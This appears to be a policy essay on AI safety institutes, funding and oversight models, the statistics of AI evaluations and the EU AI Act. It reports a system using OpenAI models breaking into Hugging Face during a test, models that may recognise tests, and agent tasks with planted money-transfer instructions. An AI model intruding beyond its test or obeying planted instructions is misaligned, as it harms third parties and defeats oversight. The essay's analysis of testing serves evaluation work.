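Developers' reports are more useful if someone outside the company can check them. Several governments now have bodies that could do this, usually called AI safety institutes even when their official names differ. Most of them only measure, though the European Union's can also punish developers. None has set a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

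### Three names in three years

NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still using the old term in December. NIST adopted the new term, and its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre's new name and mandate. The centre still tests commercial AI models.

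The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security, mainly in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It cannot demand access to a model, set limits or issue fines. Executive Order 14409 asks developers to submit new models for review, but this is also voluntary, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The White House finalised a framework for the testing in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

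CAISI's mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which conflicts with NIST's reputation for neutrality. NIST's fire researchers had no such duty when they worked on cigarettes and mattresses, so a state that wanted a strict limit could use their tests without questioning the laboratory's impartiality.

### What $10 million buys

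According to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks appropriations, Congress let NIST spend "up to $10,000,000" on the centre in fiscal 2026, which ended in September, out of at least $55 million for all its AI work. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's figure at $11.0 million and says the administration wanted $28.0 million for 2027. The increase would absorb the whole planned rise in NIST's AI spending. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the AI programme has 93 positions and would gain 34 more. The budget would also cut about $53 million from fundamental and applied metrology and $10 million from the programme that includes fire research.

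In November the centre still received $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. It had no permanent head. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. The next one, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

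Control of CAISSI has been moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited to help run the centre about six months earlier. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and more money would not reassure anyone who doubted the findings.

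In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. The centre still publishes other work. NIST lists draft guidance on uplift studies, which are experiments that measure how much an AI system improves people's performance, and is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027. But the evaluations of named models on that list since mid-2025 are all of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's and Z.ai's. An American buyer can therefore find the government's assessment of a foreign competitor more easily than its assessment of the model they use.

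With so little money, the centre relies on companies to build some of its tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which makes evaluations for governments and businesses, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject and Scale built the test under a joint research agreement. Scale ran about 30 models on it, which got roughly half the questions right, with the best scoring about 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as having a possible harmful use.

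Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. The mattress work divided responsibilities in much the same way, but NIST designed the mattress burners itself, whereas Scale, a contractor, wrote the DualChem questions. Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. DualChem may still be a good test, but somebody with no stake in Scale ought to check it.

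### London, Brussels and the network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar job and far more money. The Associated Press comparison implies a budget of around $80 million a year, and AISI employs more than 100 technical staff. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and was called the AI Safety Institute from its founding in November 2023 until February 2025. It is not a regulator and sets no limits. Developers give it access to models, often before release, under voluntary agreements.

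The European Commission founded its AI Office in 2024 to enforce the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. The Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or take a model off the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets developers' duties, none of which is a numerical limit on what a model can do. The Office has also bought outside measurement, through a 2025 tender worth about €9 million for help in assessing risks such as cyberattacks.

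The institutes also work together through an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Its members run joint tests and publish shared advice on method, but the network has no power over developers or over its own members. Two institutes can also run an assessment together, as the British and American institutes did in July with a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports, among other things, how often the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack, with 95% confidence intervals for the success rates.

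| Body | Money or staff | How it gets models | Measures? | Sets limits? | Enforces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | About $10 million a year | Voluntary agreements | Yes | No | No |
| AISI (UK) | About $80 million a year | Voluntary agreements | Yes | No | No |
| AI Office (EU) | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand access | Yes, partly through outside experts | No, it applies duties in the AI Act | Yes |
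| International network | Its members' own | Through its members | Joint tests and shared methods | No | No |

### Why a tester might not want to be a regulator

A government can give testing and regulation to the same agency. The EPA tests cars, sets their emissions limits and penalises manufacturers that break them, and NHTSA does much the same for crash safety. In AI, the main reason to separate the two roles is access to models. AISI and CAISI depend on developers to volunteer their models, and a company has less reason to volunteer one to a body that could then stop its release.

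A regulator also tends to defend a test it has already put into a rule, as NHTSA did with the J963 dummy. A separate measurement body can admit a test is poor without losing a court case.

The drawback is that officials with the power to restrict a model may act without involving the people who measure it. In June 2026 the federal government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, days after launch. The law professor Gillian Hadfield describes the dispute in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). The government cited national security but showed almost none of its evidence, and Anthropic replied that rival models could do the same things. Hadfield objects that no neutral party could settle the dispute. A published measurement might not have ended it, but would at least have given both sides the same number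 to argue about.

### How the Health Effects Institute splits the work

In the late 1970s, the EPA and the car makers paid for separate research on exhaust and health, and neither trusted the other's results. In 1980 they founded the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Massachusetts, and agreed to each pay half of its funding. The manufacturers split their half roughly in proportion to their American sales.

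The sponsors have little control over their money once they give it to HEI. HEI's directors come from neither the EPA nor the car makers, and its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had forced out. A research committee of independent scientists asks the sponsors and others what they need to know, but the committee decides which studies to fund and supervises them. A different committee, whose members had no part in choosing or supervising the study, reviews the final report, and HEI prints their commentary alongside it. HEI publishes the results whichever side they help and takes no position on regulation. Neither a car maker nor the EPA can therefore send its contribution to a friendly researcher or bury a bad result.

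This arrangement allowed HEI to recheck the two big studies behind the 1997 particle limit. HEI also had to correct a Johns Hopkins study it had paid for, which overestimated daily deaths, and in 2003 it published the revised analyses with an expert panel's commentary. HEI would have had a reason to keep quiet about the error if it favoured the EPA, or to exaggerate it if it favoured the industry.

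An AI version of HEI would probably cost the companies little. If it had AISI's budget of about $80 million and five developers split half of it equally, each would pay $8 million a year. The harder problem is that HEI studies how pollution affects health in general, while most of what people want in AI is testing of particular models just before release. No car maker has to cancel a launch because of one HEI report, but a single AI company could lose a great deal from a pre-release test, which puts far more pressure on the tester. Car makers also had a strong reason to pay, because the EPA was going to regulate them whether or not the science was good.

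HEI is therefore a better model for the research behind AI tests than for the tests themselves. An organization like HEI would be suited to studying whether a high score on a chemistry benchmark means that a novice could make something dangerous.

### What the first American institute lacked

Jake Taylor helped establish the NIST effort in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he says that the consortium worked. More than 200 organisations joined at the start, and they developed shared practices on child safety, defence against biological threats and tracing the origin of AI-generated material. The mistake, in his view, was that the testers did not work inside and alongside the leading laboratories, which the small team had "neither the funding nor the access" to do.

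Taylor compares this to making computer chips. A factory that measures wafers after each step can find which step went wrong and still fix it, whereas testing only finished wafers shows just that one has failed. Most testing of advanced models happens at the end. Taylor's main example is an OpenAI cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, in which a system using the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to the test. Outside testers on site might have made the connection sooner, though this is uncertain.

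Taylor wants Congress to pay for these embedded teams, and wants CAISSI to publish some of its evaluations so that federal agencies can require suppliers to pass them. NIST has already agreed to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI before it buys. Embedded testers may come to see things as the company does. To counter this, Taylor proposes publishing the methods so that others can check the work, and he points out that the algorithms protecting federal data are public too.

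The comparison with cryptography holds only in part. Publishing an encryption algorithm doesn't weaken it, because its security depends on a secret key, but a set of test questions loses much of its value once developers can train on it. Scale kept DualChem's data private for this reason. CAISSI could still publish how it writes, scores and repeats a test while keeping the questions secret.

### Who else could pay

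IFP, the think tank behind the campaign for a NIST foundation, points out that AI companies pay many times what the government can, and that NIST's budget and hiring move slowly. A foundation could use private donations to pay visiting scientists closer to market rates or to start a project within weeks. Congress has created seven such foundations for research agencies, and they have raised an average of $67 for every federal dollar spent on running them. That average may overstate what a NIST foundation would raise, since medical research attracts donors more easily than measurement does. The serious objection is that the donors with the most interest in AI testing are the AI companies and their investors. IFP itself calls safeguards against conflicts of interest a key challenge. HEI's rules would help, because a donor that cannot choose the project or the scientist has much less influence.

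The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse choose the auditors for AI developers that opt in. The clearinghouse would also accredit the private auditors and collect the developers' fees. The memo's premise that safety claims rely "entirely" on companies and vendors they choose overlooks the testing that AISI and CAISI do. But there is good evidence for assigning and paying auditors centrally, from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat that Esther Duflo and three other economists published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings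 rechecked. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then polluted less.

The Gujarat audits were compulsory, though, and the auditors measured smoke and waste water by settled methods. The clearinghouse is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could stay out of it, and its auditors would need a test whose results could be judged right or wrong.

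Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers and charges them for it. According to Taylor, the leading AI laboratories would fund the new body, and it would test models that they volunteered up to thirty days before release. The laboratories have the money, the models and many of the people who know how to test them, so they could start without waiting for Congress. Taylor objects that the arrangement "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". Taylor's embedded teams would also work inside the laboratories, but Congress would pay them. The new body would also lack two safeguards that FINRA has. Nearly all brokers who deal with the public must join FINRA by law, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves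 its rules and can overturn its penalties.

Hadfield and colleagues at the nonprofit Fathom want the government to license private verifiers. The Great American AI Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would make verification compulsory for the most powerful models. The verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report to CAISSI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block the release. Hadfield's best argument is that a compulsory market would draw more money and people into testing. The strongest independent testing comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

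Such a market could also reward leniency if developers choose and pay their verifiers, as the Gujarat results suggest, and a licence is a weak safeguard unless somebody rechecks the work. The plan would also have CAISSI, which now only measures, define acceptable risk together with the White House science office, the security agencies and outside experts. The centre has $10 million, an acting director and no law of its own. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a separate Obernolte bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the time its new members take their seats in January 2027 has to start again.

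Hadfield argues against just giving CAISSI the money because "the tests don't exist yet" and a competitive industry would invent them faster. That may be right, and it's a good reason to pay for more testers. It is a weaker reason to let a court block a model based on their findings, because the court would first have to decide whether the test was any good.

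## Are AI evaluations good enough to carry a legal requirement?

"Evaluation" can mean several different exercises, and some would stand up in court much better than others. The most common is a benchmark, a set of hundreds or thousands of questions. The tester puts them to a model and counts the right answers, as Scale did with DualChem. A program can mark multiple-choice questions, but a second language model, called the judge, usually marks longer answers against written criteria.

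In an agent task, the model gets tools, such as a command line, and has to complete a job that takes many steps. Cybersecurity testers often use capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must break into a program or computer to find a hidden line of text. Marking is easy because the model either finds the text or doesn't. A cyber range is a larger version, in which the model works its way through a mock company's simulated computer network.

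In expert probing, or red-teaming, specialists spend days trying to get a model to give dangerous help or ignore its safeguards, without following a fixed script. In an uplift study, researchers give some volunteers an AI system and others only the internet, and compare how well the two groups do.

### How much one score can tell

Suppose a model answers 61 of 100 questions correctly. The standard error is the square root of 0.61 × 0.39 / 100, which is about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the model's true rate probably lies between about 51% and 71%. A legal limit of 70% would fall inside that range. Narrowing the range to three points either way would take about 1,000 questions.

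This calculation assumes that the questions are unrelated, but agent tests often have few tasks and many attempts at each. Suppose the 100 results are ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and that attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of 0.3. The squared standard error is then 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large. The 100 attempts give about as much information as 27 unrelated questions, and the interval widens to about 43 to 79.

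The right interval also depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST's *New Report* introduces a statistical guide, published in February 2026, that distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. A regulator usually wants to know generalised accuracy, which is less certain. The difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalised accuracy.

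An average score can also hide how consistently a model answers the same question. NIST describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables of data, models were fairly consistent from one attempt to the next. When judging whether arguments were logically valid, they were more likely to get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

Testers can turn down a model's randomness, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that some variation remains even at the lowest setting, partly because providers process many users' requests together. Few testers have reported this variation. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 question sets and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

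### Three joint exercises

The closest AI counterpart to the nine-laboratory Peugeot study is a set of three joint exercises by the institutes' international network. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews them together.

In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three question sets, covering school mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in fourteen languages. This was the right design for an interlaboratory study, but the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, thought at least two of the sets were probably saturated, meaning that good models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Laboratories agree easily when nearly every answer is right, so this was a weak test of reproducibility. The institutes mainly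 wanted to learn how to run a test together.

The second exercise tested the safety of chatbots in several languages. The third, in 2025, tested agents and was the largest. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of work, one led by Singapore and the other by the UK.

Singapore's strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models were given 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with tools that imitated email, banking and other services. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as creating a false identity. Others were harmless but led the model to a file containing a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger. The safe response was to refuse the harmful requests and do the harmless tasks without obeying the hidden instruction. One model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the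 other between 14% and 35%. Each model attempted each task only once, so sampling error alone is about eight points either way, and many of the gaps between languages could be due to chance.

Marking was a bigger problem. Human annotators and two more models marked the same results. The models' marks differed from the humans' on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the model and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one task the agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts, and the models classed the request as innocent. The humans also disagreed with one another. For example, some thought it acceptable to send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name, and some were more willing than others to mark a result as impossible to assess.

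The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India has no institute in the network. Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks and worked on the Kiswahili versions, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any models itself. The people best placed to notice an unreliable Kiswahili judge therefore had little control over it. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the records whether this caused the errors.

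In the cybersecurity strand, the British, Australian and EU testers ran two other models on two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles. After running a common baseline, each team varied different settings. They learned a lot about the settings but not much about how much scores differ between institutes.

Seah and colleagues had two models, E and F, try each of the 79 easier puzzles ten times. Model F solved 57% of these puzzles on some attempts but not others, and Model E did so on 49%. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference. In the statistical analysis, raising the models' randomness made E worse and left F unaffected, but the closing recommendations list F as the model that got worse. Such an error does little harm in a research report, but a defence lawyer would use it to challenge the evaluation.

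Some failures came from the test itself. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file called encrypt.txt when the file was called encrypt.py, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Keyword searches found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of F's failed attempts and 13% of E's. The models could still have solved these puzzles by other routes, so the faults lowered the scores by an unknown amount.

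Even careful laboratories may not be testing the same thing, because different companies can host the same model with different settings, some of which noticeably weaken it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to compare a few early results with the developer's published score and investigate large differences. This check is sensible in research, but a regulator could not rely on it alone, because the developer's score is the number the regulator is trying to verify.

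Adan and colleagues list no later published exercise, but smaller efforts continue. The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes (2026) jointly tested how agents expose data during ordinary use, when nobody is trying to trick them. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes similar work on question sets.

### Whether a high score means a dangerous model

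A regulator also needs a score to track some real danger, but claims based on tests often go beyond what the tests measure. Keller and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that measures accuracy on maths problems but is cited as evidence of mathematical reasoning.

Even a respected benchmark can fail. Developers used SWE-bench Verified for years to compare how well models fix real software bugs. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure inflates scores and faulty checks lower them, so correcting for both requires going through the problems.

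A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. In the 2025 joint exercise, one model scored about eight points higher on handling sensitive information in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that checked the Farsi results concluded that the model was worse at using the tools in Farsi, not more cautious, so it often started a harmful task and failed to finish it. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

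The gap between a question set and the danger it is meant to represent is widest in biology. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. That summer, Hong and colleagues tested whether such models would help beginners in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports the study. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet on laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic material.

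AI made no statistically significant difference. About 5.2% of the group with AI (four people) completed the core set of tasks, against 6.6% of the group without it (five people). But the trial was too small to rule out a real effect. The 95% interval runs from roughly nine points worse with AI to six points better, so AI could have nearly doubled the completion rate. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five separate tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

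The trial is good evidence that o3's score exaggerated what a beginner could do with such a model in 2025. It is weaker evidence about later models, and it took months to run and publish. If a law required such a trial for every new model, most results would arrive after the model had been replaced.

### Low scores and weak testers

Unlike a car, which passes an emissions test by being clean, a model would pass a test for dangerous abilities by doing badly. It can do badly because the tester gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. A developer that wanted to pass might therefore need only a half-hearted test, without anything like the defeat devices that carmakers have used to cheat on emissions tests.

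Testers therefore try to bring out a model's full ability, which they call elicitation, by repeatedly rewording the instructions and adjusting the settings. They risk fitting the instructions to the questions used for the reported score. To avoid this, the network's guidance suggests using a handful of questions for exploring and 70% to 80% for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20% to 30% unseen until the final run. This makes the score fairer but less precise. If a tester keeps back 25 of 100 questions and the model gets 61% of those right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 80%.

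A model's score also depends on how many tokens, the fragments of words it reads and writes, testers allow it to use. In the joint exercise, Model E solved almost no more puzzles when testers doubled its allowance of 2.5 million tokens, even though it had used up the original allowance on about 81% of the hard puzzles it failed. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may make better use of the extra tokens. A legal procedure that fixed the allowance at 2.5 million might therefore have given a fair result for Model E but a misleading one for its successors.

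No tester can rule out that a more skilled tester would have got a higher score from the same model. But a law could require a minimum effort, such as a set number of tokens and days of expert work, and treat a low score as valid only if the tester had met that minimum.

Cyber tests also quickly become too easy for new models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended test network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke into its hardest network in every run they completed. That network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into it, while GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were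 off, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

A range that models have already beaten can still show that a new model has reached the same level, but not which of two models that beat it every time is more dangerous.

### What NIST has published

Keller and colleagues list open questions on ten topics, and a defence lawyer could use most of them. The questions include how well pre-release tests predict later harm, how much results depend on a task's wording, when an AI model is fit to act as judge in an evaluation, and how to reconcile benchmarks that disagree.

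NIST has started to answer some of them. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to choosing, running and reporting question sets and similar tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gave the agency findings from the university's researchers on how reliably AI agents work. The statistical guide followed in February, and the international network drew on the January draft for its own guidance in July.

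The network's guidance is useful but narrow. It covers automated tests that others have already written, but not tests of agents, expert probing, tests of a model's tendencies or uplift studies. These include most of the tests a regulator would need for dangerous abilities. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

The AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST launched in July 2026, comes closer to the agency's traditional role. According to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), outside organisations supply unpublished datasets, each with a suitable task. Developers submit their models, and NIST scores them all the same way. Developers' scores are comparable because the data are secret and one laboratory does the scoring. The platform is voluntary, and it does not yet test for dangerous abilities, since the first tasks involve analysing images in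 quantum science, genomics and public safety. A regulator could still use the same arrangement for harder subjects.

The draft guidance on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, came out in November with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. These studies need guidance because a trial with too few volunteers can miss an important effect, as the biology trial may have done.

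### Can a test predict without a theory?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that better benchmarks will not solve the problem. In their view, a crash test is useful because physics lets engineers use the result to predict what would happen in crashes nobody has staged. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects people at 50 kilometres an hour should also protect them at any lower speed. Drug trials rely on biology in the same way. A patient's weight affects how the body handles a dose, so results in people of one weight predict results in others of similar weight.

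No such theory exists for deep learning, the method behind current AI models. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts well, using whatever patterns work, and researchers mostly cannot tell which patterns those are. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. In the regulator's test, every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help". The toy could pass by refusing anything with that word, but later answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb". They conclude that nobody can know whether a benchmark predicts future behaviour, "regardless of its size". They want human approval for any high-risk decision that such a model makes, and clear warnings on lower-risk products.

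The best reply starts from their concession that approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain. A drug trial can predict results without a full explanation because the patients resemble the people who will take the drug. The toy's regulator could do the same by collecting several thousand things that real children say to such toys and picking test requests from them at random. The failure rate in the test would then estimate the failure rate in use, with a calculable error. This is what NIST calls generalised accuracy, and sample size matters a great deal when estimating it.

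The theory behind crash tests is also less reliable than the tests make it seem. Early airbags inflated hard enough to catch an unbelted man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash, and they sometimes killed people in slower crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety attributes more than 290 deaths to frontal airbags in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. Passing a test at high speed did not guarantee safety at lower speeds. Regulators learned this from accident records and changed the rules.

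But random sampling works only when future use resembles the sample. A criminal looking for help with a weapon will keep rewording the request until something works, so an average failure rate is a poor guide to the criminal's chance of success. Sampling is also poor at detecting rare disasters. If a model passes 3,000 random tests in a row, its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, which would still allow thousands of failures among millions of requests. Stanovsky and colleagues are therefore mostly wrong about everyday reliability but largely right about deliberate misuse and rare catastrophes, the main dangers that AI safety laws address.

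### The tests closest to legal use

Agent tasks whose outcomes a program can check come closest to being good enough for a legal requirement, if the tasks are private and a public laboratory runs them. Success on these tasks needs little interpretation. If a model breaks into a well-designed test network, that is enough to show it can, without any theory of deep learning. If it succeeds in all ten of ten runs, its true success rate is at least 74% with 95% confidence. Ten failures are much less informative, because at the same confidence level the true success rate could be as high as 26%, and the tester may have done a poor job.

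A regulator could therefore impose further duties, such as stronger safeguards or tighter security, when a model succeeds at a test, but should not treat a failure as proof that the model is safe. Someone would still have to check each success for cheating and setup errors, like the one that helped the models in AISI's network.

Question sets are better used as advice to buyers, like the treadwear grade, or as a cheap first screen, provided that the tester publishes the interval with the score. They should not decide on their own whether a company has broken the law.

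Uplift studies are too slow for routine compliance, but they could help calibrate AI tests, much as experiments on donated bodies help calibrate crash dummies. If researchers ran a few large trials alongside cheaper tests, they could work out how much real-world help a given score represents. That would give regulators some basis for choosing a limit, which they now lack.

A law can require expert probing and a record of what the experts tried, but it cannot sensibly set a pass mark because two teams will find different things. Tests of how a model tends to behave are the least ready, because a model may recognise the test and because automated judges and people often disagreed in the joint exercise about what counted as safe.

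## Have AI rules come before the means to measure compliance?

Governments have made AI rules without waiting for better tests. The European Union's AI Act, a New York City law on hiring software and a US executive order of June 2026 all depend on measuring something about an AI system. The EU ordered tests before anyone had written the standards for them. New York had a decades-old formula but let employers decide whether they had to use it. The White House gave agencies 60 days to devise a test and classified the result.

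### Europe's missing standards

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Some of its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or marks exams, and on AI built into products such as medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their makers must declare that level in the instructions. The Act sets no number for accuracy and no method for measuring it. Makers must also test their systems against metrics and thresholds that they set themselves in advance.

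Accuracy is hard to define for many of these systems. Suppose a program recommends 50 of 1,000 applicants for a job. The employer can later see how well its hires perform, but not how the other 950 applicants would have done, so nobody can count the good applicants the program missed. The program's maker could easily measure how often it agrees with human recruiters instead, but a program that copied the recruiters' prejudices would score well.

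The EU planned to fill this gap with harmonised standards, European technical standards that companies can follow to be presumed compliant. In May 2023, before the Act was final, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by the end of April 2025, but the two bodies missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to speed up the work and aimed to finish the main standards in late 2026, after the high-risk duties were due to start that August. The first draft to reach public comment covered quality management, a company's internal procedures and responsibilities, which are easier to standardise than accuracy.

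The Act's drafters knew that measurement methods were missing. Article 15(2) tells the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with metrology bodies among others. But it sets no deadline or budget. The American law on hormone-disrupting chemicals did set a deadline, though it was missed.

### Repair or retreat?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. Under its plan they would start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. The European Parliament and national governments dropped the link to the standards and kept only the two fixed dates. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month, less than a week before the original deadline. The duties now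 apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

One can read this as a fix. A company that has to prove its system's accuracy without an agreed method has the same complaint that car makers had about the J963 dummy. In 1972 the Sixth Circuit responded to that complaint by delaying the requirement until the dummy was ready.

High-risk systems must also keep logs, come with clear instructions and allow a person to oversee them. The amendment postponed these duties to the same dates, even though an inspector can check whether a company keeps logs without any new measurement science. That is one argument for calling the delay a retreat. Another is that the Commission was under heavy pressure to delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The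 Commission refused the next day, but four months later it proposed a delay of up to 16 months for uses such as hiring.

The amendment seems to repair the accuracy rule but pull back on much of the rest. It also repeats the original mistake of setting dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission's version would have avoided this, but it would have given companies with an interest in delay some influence over when their own duties began, because industry experts do much of the work on European standards.

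### Evaluating the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate such a model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art".

The law did not define those protocols, and few of them existed. El Filali and Bedar (2026) write in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the Act makes evaluation a legal duty but leaves developers to define what it means technically. They think lawmakers deliberately left out a detailed method because it would soon be out of date. Their explanation is plausible, because if the drafters had written SWE-bench Verified into the Act in 2024, developers would now be legally required to run a discredited test.

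A code of practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission's AI Office and published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply until a harmonised standard exists. The code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must make a serious effort at elicitation and give evaluators enough time; the code suggests at least 20 working days. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless they can find none who are qualified or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

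Under the code, each developer defines its own levels of risk, decides which are acceptable and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. Crash-test rules written this way would specify the dummy and the barrier in some detail but let each car maker choose its own head injury limit. The AI Office can challenge a developer's reasoning, but it has no number of its own to compare with the developer's. Most large Western developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

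Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone under it until August 2026, and models on the market before the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the rules of places that host no leading developer and found that only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Most of the others address evaluation in some form, but just 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. The paper also cites the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against the leading developers politically fragile.

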